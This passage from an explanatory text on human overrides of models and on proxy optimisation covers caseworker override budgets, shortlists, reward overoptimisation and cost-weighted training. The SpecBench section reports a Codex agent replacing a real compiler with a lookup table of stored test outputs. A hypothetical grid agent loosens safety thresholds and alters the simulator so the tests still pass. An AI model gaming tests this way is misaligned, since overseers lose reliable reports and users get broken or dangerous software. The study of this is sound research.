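The rule so far assumes that overrides are unlimited. In practice, a doctor who overrides constantly will run out of places on the programme or exhaust the supervisor's patience. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) ask how someone with a limited number of overrides should spread them over time.

The paper's example is housing for homeless people. In each period two households arrive and only one can get housing. The default rule gives it to the household that is worse off at the start, but a caseworker can override the rule and give it to the other household. The goal in the paper's model is total improvement, so an override is worthwhile if the other household would improve more. Not everyone would accept that goal. Evaluators often judge services by outcomes such as whether a household stays housed, but official policy often puts the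 most vulnerable first.

If the two improvements are independent draws from the same distribution, the worse-off household gains more half the time and an override is useless. The other half of the time, the gain from overriding is the difference between the improvements. The caseworker sees this gain and has to decide whether to spend an override on it. Write V(n, r) for the total welfare that the caseworker can expect with n periods and r overrides left. The best policy is to override when the gain is at least

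V(n − 1, r) − V(n − 1, r − 1)

which is what the override would be worth if the caseworker kept it.

Suppose a caseworker has one override to use over two periods. In each period there is a ½ chance that overriding would bring a gain, and the size of the gain follows an exponential distribution with mean 10. In the last period the caseworker has no reason to save the override and should use it on any gain, so an override kept until then is worth ½ × 10 = 5 on average. The caseworker should therefore override in the first period only if the gain is above 5, which has a probability of ½ × e^(−½), or about 30%.

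Following this policy yields 8.03 points on average. Overriding at the first opportunity yields 7.5, because half the time the caseworker uses the override at once for an average of 10, and otherwise carries it forward at a value of 5. Someone who could see both periods in advance would get 8.75. The policy's improvement over overriding at the first opportunity is therefore a little under half of what perfect foresight would add.

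The caseworker should be choosier when more time is left. With one override available, the threshold is 8.03 with three periods remaining and 10.27 with four. A second override lowers the three-period threshold sharply, to 1.97.

*Budgeting Discretion* proves, as its main theorem, that how often an optimal caseworker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of improvements and not on its size, given the time left, the number of overrides and the chance that the default is already right. If every improvement were a hundred times larger, the gain from each override would be too, but so would the value of keeping an override for later, so the same cases would clear the threshold. Adding a fixed amount to every household's improvement also changes nothing, because the gain is the difference between two improvements and the fixed amount cancels. The proof is by induction from the final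 period, showing that if the value of the remaining overrides scales with the improvements when n − 1 periods are left, it also does so when n are left.

This is consistent with the single-case rule. The size of u mattered a great deal in that rule because an override gave up the model's lead, which stayed fixed while the omitted payoff varied. Here an override gives up future gains, which grow along with present ones.

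The shape of the distribution of gains affects when an override is worth using. Pokharel and colleagues compared distributions with the same mean improvement of 1 in the two-period problem. With a fairly thin tail, the threshold was 0.37 and the caseworker used the override in the first period 33% of the time. With a heavier tail, the threshold rose to 0.58 and first-period use fell to 28%, so a gain of 0.5 would justify a first-period override only with the thinner tail. For one extremely heavy-tailed distribution, simulated first-period use was under 1%, though Pokharel and colleagues warn that such estimates are unstable. Over twenty periods with five overrides, a caseworker facing thin-tailed gains uses them at a nearly even rate, while one facing heavy-tailed gains keeps most of them for the end.

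Real caseworkers don't see the gain exactly. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that the threshold rule could apply instead to the expected gain, given what the person does see. In the earlier rule's terms, the doctor would override only if k·s − d reached the value of a saved override. If that value is 5, k is one half and the model's lead, d, is 2, the doctor should wait for an impression of at least 14, instead of acting on anything above 4. They expect the result about shape to hold if the noise grows in proportion to the gains, but don't know whether it would hold with noise of a fixed size.

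### Overrides in St Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records from homelessness services in St Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelter, the less intensive option, or in transitional housing, which was scarce. The caseworkers had no scoring formula, so there was no official recommendation to override. The researchers reconstructed one by training a small decision tree on 34 facts about each household, such as income, disability and number of children. They counted a placement as an override when it differed from the tree's prediction, which happened in 21.3% of placements.

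An *upgrade* moved a household from predicted shelter to transitional housing, and *rationing* did the opposite. Both varied with the supply of places. In weeks after 4.4 more households than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing, the odds of rationing were 19% lower and the odds of an upgrade were 10% higher, though the upgrade estimate was not statistically significant by the usual standard. When more households had left emergency shelter, caseworkers rationed more and upgraded less. The model predicts this pattern if free places make an override easier.

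Almost anyone would also predict this pattern. The paper acknowledges that the pattern doesn't distinguish its model from the simpler idea that discretion responds to scarcity, and treats it as a consistency check.

The timing of overrides is even harder to interpret. The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 41% lower in December than in October, when the federal fiscal year begins. In the model, using overrides early is best when gains have a thin tail. But households that have waited through a weekend may arrive in worse shape, and staffing changes over the week and the year. The researchers also tested whether the link between spare places and overrides strengthened as the fiscal year went on, which would be another sign of budgeting, and found no evidence that it did. They present the calendar patterns only as a description.

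A deeper problem is that the data contain neither the routine nor the gains. Some apparent overrides are probably the tree's mistakes, and the researchers can't estimate how many. When they varied the tree's depth from two levels to six, the override rate stayed between about 20% and 23%, and the main associations stayed within their original margins of error. This suggests that the results don't depend much on the choice of depth, but it can't show that caseworkers had any such routine in mind.

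There is some evidence that the upgrades were well chosen. In *Discretionary Trees*, an earlier study of homelessness placements, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) found that caseworkers mostly used discretion for less vulnerable households. The households they upgraded stood to benefit significantly more than randomly chosen ones would have, but those they moved to less intensive help did not show unusually small benefits. Each household received only one placement, so these benefits rest on estimates of what would have happened otherwise. The findings suggest that caseworkers could recognise who would gain from housing, as the budgeting model assumes.

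### When a model with different preferences helps

Many models offer a shortlist instead of a single recommendation, and the person chooses from it. If the person's choices are noisy, the best shortlist may come from a model that ranks the options differently than the person would.

In the maps example from *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Alice mistakes her second-best route for her best one in ten times. If the application shared her true ranking and showed her its top two routes, she would still make that mistake just as often. If it wrongly ranked her third-best route above her second-best, it would show her the best and the third-best. She never confuses those two, so she would pick the best route 100% of the time instead of 90%.

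This gain of 0.1 assumes that only the best route is worth anything to Alice. If the second-best were worth 90% as much, her mistakes would hardly matter and the gain would shrink to 0.01. Under the original assumption, she is better off with the application's shortlist only if it includes her best route more than nine times in ten.

The paper's first theorem covers noisy models as well as noisy people. Swapping two options in the ranking of a model that agrees with the person helps if they are the two the person values least, but hurts if one is the person's favourite. Either way, the model becomes less likely to show the better of the two and more likely to show the worse one, which the person can more easily reject for an alternative. This helps when that alternative is more valuable, but hurts when the option no longer shown was the favourite. When only the favourite has any value, the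 ideal model puts it first and ranks the rest in the reverse of the person's order.

Between these extremes, swapping two middling options tends to help if the person is reasonably accurate, the two options are far apart in the person's ranking, and another option is much more valuable than either. It hurts if the person's choices are very noisy, because they can't reliably reject the worse option, or if both options are nearly as good as the favourite.

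A shared shortlist has to serve people who want different things. One study tested this with about 5,000 people's rankings of sushi, limited to five kinds, with a model choosing three to show. It treated each recorded ranking as the person's true preference and added simulated mistakes. When people made many mistakes, most gained from a well-chosen menu. Once people were accurate enough, every menu helped a smaller share of them, because a person who already chooses well has little to gain from a shorter list and may lose a favourite.

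The model in the paper also ignores the order in which options appear, although people often favour whatever comes first. And it allows no choice from outside the list, so the person can correct the algorithm's ranking of the options shown but can't add any that the algorithm left out. The hospital's list for doctors stopped at the 55th percentile of predicted cost, so it would not have prompted an override for a patient at the 40th percentile who was going without care.

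## When the model searches hard for a high score

The care programme's model scores patients who already exist, and a doctor can look through the ones near the threshold. Other systems search for something that will score well. A coding agent, for example, can write hundreds of versions of a program and keep the one that passes the most tests, and the person in charge may see only that version.

More search makes the optimiser's curse worse, but if the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to the goal, a higher score still means a better option on average. The greater danger is that the search reaches options unlike those on which anyone checked the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may well be better, so picking the longest of three will work fairly well,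 but a system that searches thousands for the longest will probably find one that is padded.

The philosopher Sven Neth calls the result *proxy failure*: optimising the proxy raises it while the true goal falls.

### Why omitted features run down to nothing

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a simple model of how this happens. The world has several features, and people want more of each. Each feature has a lowest possible level, and raising any feature uses limited resources. People give a system a proxy that depends on only some of the features, and the system changes the world bit by bit towards the highest proxy value it can reach.

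Their example is a feed that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each is given a number, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the example models by capping the sum of the four squares at 100. The best possible result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. But well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers have the system maximise revenue plus engagement. If none of the four can go below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

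The two zeros would appear whatever the numbers were. If diversity were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy, which doesn't include diversity. Spending those resources on revenue would raise the proxy, so the system couldn't have reached the highest possible value yet. The same argument applies to every feature the proxy leaves out, so at the highest value all of them must be at their minimum, regardless of how the system searches or how much people value those features.

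### When people end up worse off

A feature can fall to its minimum without making things worse overall. Neth shows this with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true value is x + y, but only happiness is easy to measure, so the proxy is x. Neither can go below zero, and resources impose the limit

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

so each extra unit of either costs twice as much as the one before. The best possible state has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A system that maximises x drives y to zero and x to about 4.25, which is then the whole of the true value.

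The true value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the system starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2). The table shows the path from (3, 3), assuming the system doesn't change beauty until it runs out of spare resources.

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every step. The true value also rises while there are resources to spare, then falls faster and faster. The last unit of beauty yields only 0.08 units of happiness.

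Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push the true value as low as you like, provided that some feature the proxy omits can fall far enough and that a condition Neth calls Compactness holds. Compactness requires that, for every level of value, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Going far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level.

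Neth objects that the argument relies too heavily on the proviso. The happiness example satisfies Compactness, yet someone who starts at (2, 2) gains, because beauty can't go below zero. Compactness is also too strict, since it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. In that case, every state that resources allow is at least as good as the limit, and those states go on for ever (the condition ignores the features' minimum levels). Squeezing x + y onto a scale from 0 to 1 creates such a limit without changing the ranking of states. Maximising happiness would do the same kind of damage as before, but Compactness would no longer hold.

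Neth suggests two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in any state with the highest possible true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its minimum, so it can't produce the best state when this condition holds. The example meets the condition, because its best state has 3.32 units of beauty. But people may still end up better off than they began, as they do when they start from (2, 2).

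*Actual Balance* rules that out. It requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. The condition holds if today's state is (3, 3), which is worth 6, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails if today's state is (2, 2), which is worth only 4.

Actual Balance is the more useful condition for someone deciding whether to let a system run unchecked, because a person who knows the goal can often tell whether it holds without measuring anything. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. If no number of papers could make up for every one of them being insignificant, and today's papers have some significance, maximising the count will eventually leave the department worse off than it is now.

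The gap in true value between the best state and the one that maximises the proxy also limits how much better measurement is worth. In the happiness example the gap is 2.40, so it would be worth giving up to 2.40 of value to find out and maximise the true value if the alternative were to maximise happiness to the end. However, none of these results shows how soon the decline begins.

### How much search is too much

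Gao and colleagues measured the turning point for language models. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large model with 6 billion parameters instead. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller models on its choices. A small model's score was the proxy, and the large model's score represented the true goal. The researchers then optimised the proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n*, a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, further training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher.

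With both methods the true score rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed the curve

true score = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants for a given proxy and d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers. (Its square is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n.) The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Distance grows very slowly with n, so the decline can take a long time. If the true score peaked at the best of 100 answers, the formula implies that the whole gain would disappear only at about the best of 5 million. The researchers chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted what happened up to 60,000.

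More data and larger proxy models both gave better true scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much search a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data and K is the amount of search, measured by d². Once K passes roughly ln M, more search has little left to gain and may do harm. For best-of-n, this means that n should grow at most in proportion to M. More data also buys surprisingly little, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

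They tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for people, and the best true score followed the predicted curve closely. A curve in plain ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. In both studies a model defined the true goal, so neither can detect the errors that arise when people's recorded choices differ from what they want. The safe amount of search may therefore be smaller in practice.

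### Programs that pass the tests

Software shows the problem more directly, because researchers can hide some tests from the system. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set coding agents 30 large tasks, from a file parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. The hidden tests combined the same features, as real users would, and added no new requirements.

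One task was to build a compiler for the C programming language. During the search, OpenAI's agent Codex produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a 2,900-line lookup table. Codex had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs, so its new program only had to recognise each test program and print the stored output. The lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept it because it scored higher on the visible tests.

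This is a clear case of proxy failure, but such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but failed together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between the two scores *reward hacking*, which usually means earning a high score without doing the intended task. They use the term broadly, since an agent may fail the hidden tests just because combining features is difficult.

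Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap. In an earlier version of the work, agents tried to speed up 43 small programs that run on graphics processors. The visible score was a program's speed in isolation, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The share of tasks that had improved on the visible score was higher than the share that had improved on the hidden one, by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and 57.8 points after 100. The difference could grow without any program getting worse, so it is clearer evidence of wasted effort than of harm.

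The behaviour persists in newer models. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that on hard tasks nearly every coding model tested searched for the answer instead of working it out.

### Why competence can make things worse

A proxy can fail badly even when it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a world with three states: an ordinary state worth 0 per step, an unpleasant preparatory state worth −1, and a goal with a large reward. Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the system takes 100 steps on average to get from the ordinary state to the preparatory one. In the preparatory state, it can stay or move to the goal, which sends it back to the ordinary state. Repeating this cycle earns about 0.19 per step.

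Now suppose the proxy gives the preparatory state +1 instead of −1 and is otherwise correct. Going round earns 0.21 per step on the proxy, but staying in the preparatory state earns 1. A system that maximises the proxy will therefore stay there for ever and earn a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. A system that learns from people's choices can easily make such errors. If someone chooses vegetables over ice cream for their health, the system may infer that they like vegetables.

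Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the worry to very capable systems. An electricity company might use a coding agent to maintain the software that runs its grid. An agent acting at random would probably do little harm, because even getting a change accepted takes skill. A highly capable agent rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests would be more dangerous. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent could reduce them by loosening the thresholds, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. This could cause a catastrophic blackout.

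The paper's main theorem concerns how much a proxy must convey about people's preferences if a very capable system is to avoid catastrophe. Under its assumptions, the information must be at least

(1/p) × D

Here p is the greatest chance that a capable system could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the circumstances it might face. D depends on how far the minimum acceptable result is above what the system would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary objective. If the acceptable level is 0.5 and the arbitrary objective's result (its average plus half its standard deviation) is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits. The first factor is large because any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer needs to identify a long list of alternatives.

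The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad would teach the system nothing about other blackouts. A second version lets the system generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Real preferences have much more structure. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining how skill can turn a harmless error into a disaster than for estimating how likely a disaster is.

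The same paper proves that limiting how hard the system optimises can help. However little information the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and level of optimisation does better than the harmless starting point, provided that the equally good starting policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. Weak optimisation steers the system towards the better ones without pushing it to extremes. Marklund and his co-authors call this "Goldilocks' Law". The law doesn't specify the right level, and limiting optimisation also limits the good a system can do.

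### Changing the proxy

The rule for a single case helps a doctor override the cost model one patient at a time. But nobody can review every step of a long search, so people have to override the search as a whole, by changing what the system maximises or by stopping it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this as a series of regular checks. At each one, the person looks at the results so far and sends a new proxy, leaves the old one in place or switches the system off. If the system might do anything that raises the proxy, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once, because before the next check it could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue.

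The prospects improve if the system wastes nothing, so that it lowers an omitted feature only to free resources for the proxy. The person should then build the proxy from the features that currently add the most true value for the resources they use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small moves that raise such a proxy also raise the true value. In the happiness example, once the system reaches (3.58, 3), resources spent on beauty add 50% more value than those spent on happiness. The person should therefore switch the proxy to beauty until happiness and beauty are both 3.32, which is the best possible state.

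Neth points out that this requires the person to be able to measure any feature that might enter the proxy, including those left out because they were too hard to measure, and to know how much each one currently matters. Someone who could do all that would hardly need a proxy. The person must also check often enough that the system can't move far between checks.

An alternative is to forbid the system from changing the omitted features. With beauty fixed at 3, the system can raise happiness only to 3.58, which gives a true value of 6.58. This spares the person from deciding how much beauty is worth, but they must still notice any change in beauty or in anything else that matters.

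Developers more often collect new labels and retrain the proxy as the system's behaviour changes. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, adds an amount proportional to ln k to the true score. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that each new proxy is as good as the last. New labels don't help if they have the same flaw as the old ones.

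Adding to the proxy can help or make things worse. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 percentage points to 9, but on the C compiler it grew by 25. They also tested a compiler that Anthropic's Claude had built under continuous human supervision, with a suite of over 900 test programs to work from. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a far smaller gap than is typical for agents working alone. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that it should have rejected. The suite contained only valid programs, so even a large proxy and careful supervision left out part of the goal.

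### Stopping when things get worse

Stopping the system requires less knowledge, because the person only needs to know whether things are getting better or worse. In what Neth calls "chill optimization", the person starts with the best proxy available, stops the system when the true value begins to fall, and then tries to build a better proxy. In the happiness example, stopping at the right moment gives 6.58 from a start at (3, 3) and 6 from a start at (2, 2). Letting the system run to the end from (2, 2) gives only 4.25. Stopping a search can therefore be worthwhile even when the full search would leave people better off than before.

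Developers can also limit the search by penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked much like stopping training early. The penalty did not improve the true score for a given distance moved. They warn that the result may depend on the settings they used.

The decline is hard to notice in time. In the compiler search, the visible score didn't show it, but the hidden tests would have shown it clearly. Anyone supervising a search therefore needs some evidence that the search doesn't optimise. If they keep using that evidence to choose between versions, it becomes part of the proxy and is no longer independent.

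Zhao and colleagues also had the models review their own progress for signs of reward hacking. On the graphics-processor tasks, two versions of this review cut the hacking rate from 78.5% to about 60%, and two others did not lower it. On a second set of tasks, one version raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. Self-review is therefore a poor substitute for a person with independent evidence.

Delay makes the problem much worse. Suppose the system in the happiness example starts at (3, 3) and the person learns of the decline only after happiness has risen 0.4 past the best stopping point. The true value is then 6.04, so nearly all the gain is gone. If happiness rises a further 0.2, the true value falls to 5.04, well below the start. The person can go back to an earlier version of the software, but restoring a community that has fallen apart is much harder. Where harm is slow to appear or hard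 to undo, the person should limit the search in advance instead of waiting for a bad sign.

The person must also work out what caused the decline. Suppose a feed's new ranking adds 1 to the true value while an unrelated recession takes away 2. The person sees a fall of 1 and stops a system that was helping. If the ranking instead takes away 1 while a good year adds 2, the person sees a rise of 1 and lets the damage continue. Even someone who knows the goal needs an estimate of what would have happened without the system, for example from a similar group of users who still have the old ranking. A correct diagnosis is then useful only if the organisation is free to stop the system and the system doesn't prevent it.

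## Correcting the model's target instead of overriding it

A developer who changes what the cost model predicts can apply knowledge of the goal to every patient at once, including those whose files no doctor opens, while a doctor who overrides the model applies it to one patient at a time. In the care programme, this change reduced the model's bias far more than doctors' overrides did. People who know what a proxy leaves out should therefore ask whether that knowledge could go into the model's design before relying on anyone to apply it case by case.

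The simplest correction is a better label, but sometimes no single label will do. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a model to help hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The workers are trying to find children at risk, but the model predicts which children the authorities will remove from their homes. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that there are often ways to protect a child without separating the family. The county also records whether the investigating social worker found the report justified and whether the family received an offer of services. It could rank calls by a combination of all three outcomes, such as this one, with weights made up for illustration:

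10 × P(removal) + 3 × P(report justified) + 1 × P(services offered)

A developer could train one model on the combined label, or train a separate model for each of its three components and combine their predictions. Perfect models would give the same ranking either way, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. But with separate models, the county could change the weights later without retraining. Someone would still have to decide how many justified reports matter as much as one removal.

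The costs of mistakes present the same choice. A developer can build them into training or apply them to the model's predictions afterwards.

### From error costs to a threshold

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) takes the example of a model that reads chest X-rays for pneumonia. A false alarm inconveniences the patient, but a missed case can be fatal. Suppose doctors judge a missed case to be 99 times as costly as a false alarm, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of pneumonia is q, treating the patient costs 1 − q on average and not treating costs 99q. Treating is the cheaper choice when

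99q > 1 − q

or in other words when q is above 1%. In general, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs.

If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the better choice depends on how likely pneumonia is. Among 1,000 patients who each have a 2% chance of it, treating everyone produces 980 false alarms, while treating no one misses 20 cases, which is as bad as 1,980 false alarms. If the chance is only 0.5%, treating everyone produces 995 false alarms, while treating no one misses 5 cases, which is as bad as 495 false alarms.

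The ratio doesn't have to be exact. If a missed case were really 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 2%, and doctors using 1% would make the wrong choice only for patients whose risk is between 1% and 2%, for whom the choice matters least.

The threshold depends on accurate probabilities. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, 2% of the patients to whom it gives a 2% chance of pneumonia turn out to have it. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) warns that calibration ensures only that probabilities are right on average. Of 1,000 patients given a 2% chance, half might really have a 0.2% chance and the other half 3.8%. If the model can't tell the two halves apart, doctors will treat everyone, at a cost of 980, when treating only the higher-risk half would cost 580. Good decisions therefore require a model that can separate patients, as well as the right threshold.

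### Should training include the costs?

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss. A standard choice is cross-entropy, which for each case is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. To build in the costs, a developer can multiply the loss by 99 whenever the patient has pneumonia. The output that minimises the expected loss is then no longer q but

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

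For a patient with a 1% chance of pneumonia, this comes to 50%. Treating everyone above 50% on the new scale is therefore the same as treating everyone above 1% on the old one. If the model gave every patient's true probability, it wouldn't matter which method the developer used.

Real models learn imperfectly, and engineers often weight the loss in the hope that the model will learn what matters most. Autor and colleagues use the term *aligned learning premise* for the idea that a model trained on people's own objective will perform better on that objective. They tested it with a deep neural network on chest X-rays and with a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on a standard collection of small photographs. In each test, they made one class 99 times as important as any other. They trained one version of the model with these weights and another on the ordinary loss,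 then converted the second version's outputs with the formula above. They scored both on the weighted loss, which only the first version had been trained to reduce. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Class with 99 times the weight | Loss with costs in training | Loss with costs applied afterwards | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
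| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

Models trained without the costs did better every time. For every condition except lung infiltration, their worst run beat the best run of the models trained with the costs. The researchers used each version's best result on the test data during training, which inflates both scores, but for pneumonia the gap held at every stage of every run.

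The effect on decisions was smaller, because a better probability changes a decision only if it moves across the threshold. The pneumonia model improved from 0.292 to 0.309 on a measure that weights correct classifications by their importance. The models for enlarged hearts and lung infiltration didn't improve.

### What the loss rewards a model for learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by dividing a classifier's task into learning to tell cases apart and choosing what to output given what it has learned. Weighting the loss gives the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive for learning.

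Their formulas let us calculate the size of this effect. Suppose the model can't yet tell apart a group of X-rays, half of which show pneumonia. Further training could split them into two equal groups, one with a 10% chance of pneumonia and one with a 90% chance. This would cut the ordinary loss by 53% but the weighted loss by only 31%. With the weights, the best outputs for the two groups are 91.7% and 99.9%, so telling them apart makes little difference. Because training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, weighted training does less to teach it such distinctions. Making all the weights larger wouldn't help, because engineers would normally compensate by training the model in smaller steps.

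Near the threshold, however, the comparison reverses. Splitting a group with a 1% chance into groups with 0.2% and 1.8% cuts the weighted loss by 15% but the ordinary loss by only 7%. Distinctions like this change who gets treated, so the theory doesn't settle which method should perform better. Autor and colleagues accept that weighting might give the best incentives when early learning is very easy.

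A simpler explanation may be that the uneven weights left the model with less information to learn from. Only 0.3% of the training X-rays showed pneumonia, and the weights gave them about 23% of the total influence. By a standard rule of thumb, a sample weighted this unevenly is about as informative as an unweighted one 5.5% of its size. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical explanation because the weighted model did better than an unweighted one whose outputs they left unconverted. But a model that ignores costs will score badly on a cost-weighted measure however much it has learned, so the comparison confirms that costs must be included at some stage without ruling out this explanation.

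### When costs belong in training

A very simple model may need the costs during training. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* (Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, 2025) gives an example that translates easily into medical terms. Half of all patients are ill, and each patient has two test readings. The second reading lies between 0 and 1 and sets the scale of the first. When the second reading is 0.9, for instance, the first averages 0.9 among ill patients and −0.9 among healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 0.9 in both groups.

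If missing an illness is 99 times as bad as treating a healthy patient, the best rule is to treat anyone whose first reading is above −2.3 times the second. A patient with readings of −0.5 and 0.9 has a 25% chance of being ill and should be treated, while one with readings of −0.5 and 0.2 has a 0.7% chance and shouldn't be. But a model that can only add up multiples of the two readings will learn to ignore the second one if it is trained without weighting the errors, because the data are symmetrical. It gives both patients the same score, so no threshold can separate them. With a suitable cost-weighted loss, the same model can learn the right rule.

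Finocchiaro and colleagues found similar gaps on real datasets, particularly with very simple models, but they don't recommend training with costs as a general rule. A more flexible model could learn how the two readings combine without the costs. How distinct the classes are may also matter. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), which studies retraining only the last layer of a network, finds that weighting helps when the classes are mildly separated and hurts when they are far apart.

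Another reason to build the costs into training is that people may apply them incorrectly. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives conditions under which training without costs is at least as good for every decision that maximises expected value, provided that whoever uses the probabilities applies the costs correctly. A doctor who sees "2%" on a screen may well send the patient home, even though the threshold for treatment is 1%. Gans therefore advises developers to keep the costs out of training when objectives may change, and to build them in when people's errors in applying them are the bigger problem. Software can prevent some of those errors without weighted training by turning the 2% into a recommendation to treat.

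### Labels from cases where experts agree

Weights and cost ratios can include only what people know about the goal and can put into numbers. Experienced staff may know more, and their past decisions will reflect some of it. A model trained on all those decisions would also copy their mistakes, so De-Arteaga and colleagues use only the decisions on which experts seem to agree.

Usually only one person has assessed each case, so the developer has to infer whether experts would agree. The developer first trains a model to predict the experts' decisions from the records. If this model gives a call at least a 95% chance of investigation, and its probabilities are accurate, workers have nearly always investigated similar calls. That could still reflect one person's habits, for example if a single worker takes most of the night calls. The developer therefore estimates how much the prediction would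 change if each worker's past decisions counted slightly more. The developer infers agreement if many workers influence the prediction and mostly push it the same way, or if no worker has much influence on it. The final model is then trained with the experts' decision as the label for cases with inferred agreement and the recorded outcome as the label for the rest.

The method captures what workers know about the goal, but not what they know about a particular case beyond the records. If their decisions depended on what callers told them, no model could reliably predict those decisions from the records, and the cases wouldn't qualify. The method can also help with selective labels, because workers' agreement can provide a label for the kinds of call they always turn away.

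De-Arteaga and colleagues first tried the method on real emergency-room records with simulated experts. The recorded outcome was admission to hospital, but the simulated goal was also to prioritise patients over 65 or in severe pain. The researchers scored each model by how often it ranked a patient who needed priority above one who didn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. A model trained on admissions scored 0.796. In one simulation, the experts wrongly turned away 72% of the younger, pain-free patients who would need admission, and a model trained only on the experts' decisions scored 0.432. The mixture scored 0.860, because those unreliable decisions weren't consistent enough for the method to use. The test suited the method, since the experts were almost always right about everyone else.

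The method's main weakness is bias that the experts share. When half of the simulated experts turned away every woman, the mixture still scored 0.816, slightly better than the 0.795 from admissions alone. When all of them did, they agreed perfectly and the score fell to 0.602. Past decisions can't show whether experts agree because they are right or because they share a prejudice. A large change in how often the model selects people from each group is one warning sign. The gap between women's and men's selection rates moved by 59 percentage points when every expert turned away women, compared with 10 to 21 points in the simulations where the method still worked. But a better label can also change these rates, as it did at the hospital, so a shift is only a reason to look more closely.

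The researchers then used 46,544 calls that Allegheny County received between 2010 and 2014, before it introduced its model. They trained one model on removals, one on workers' decisions, and one on a mixture of the two. To check the results, they held back data on which reports were justified and which families were offered services. The mixture model's highest-ranked calls included more of both than the removal model's did, and it predicted removals about as well. The model trained only on workers' decisions was much worse at predicting removals.

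The check covered only calls that workers had chosen to investigate. It also relied on the judgement of social workers, who may share the hotline workers' beliefs. The check is good evidence that the removal label misses things child-welfare staff care about, but weaker evidence that the staff are right to care about them.

### Choosing between a new target and an override

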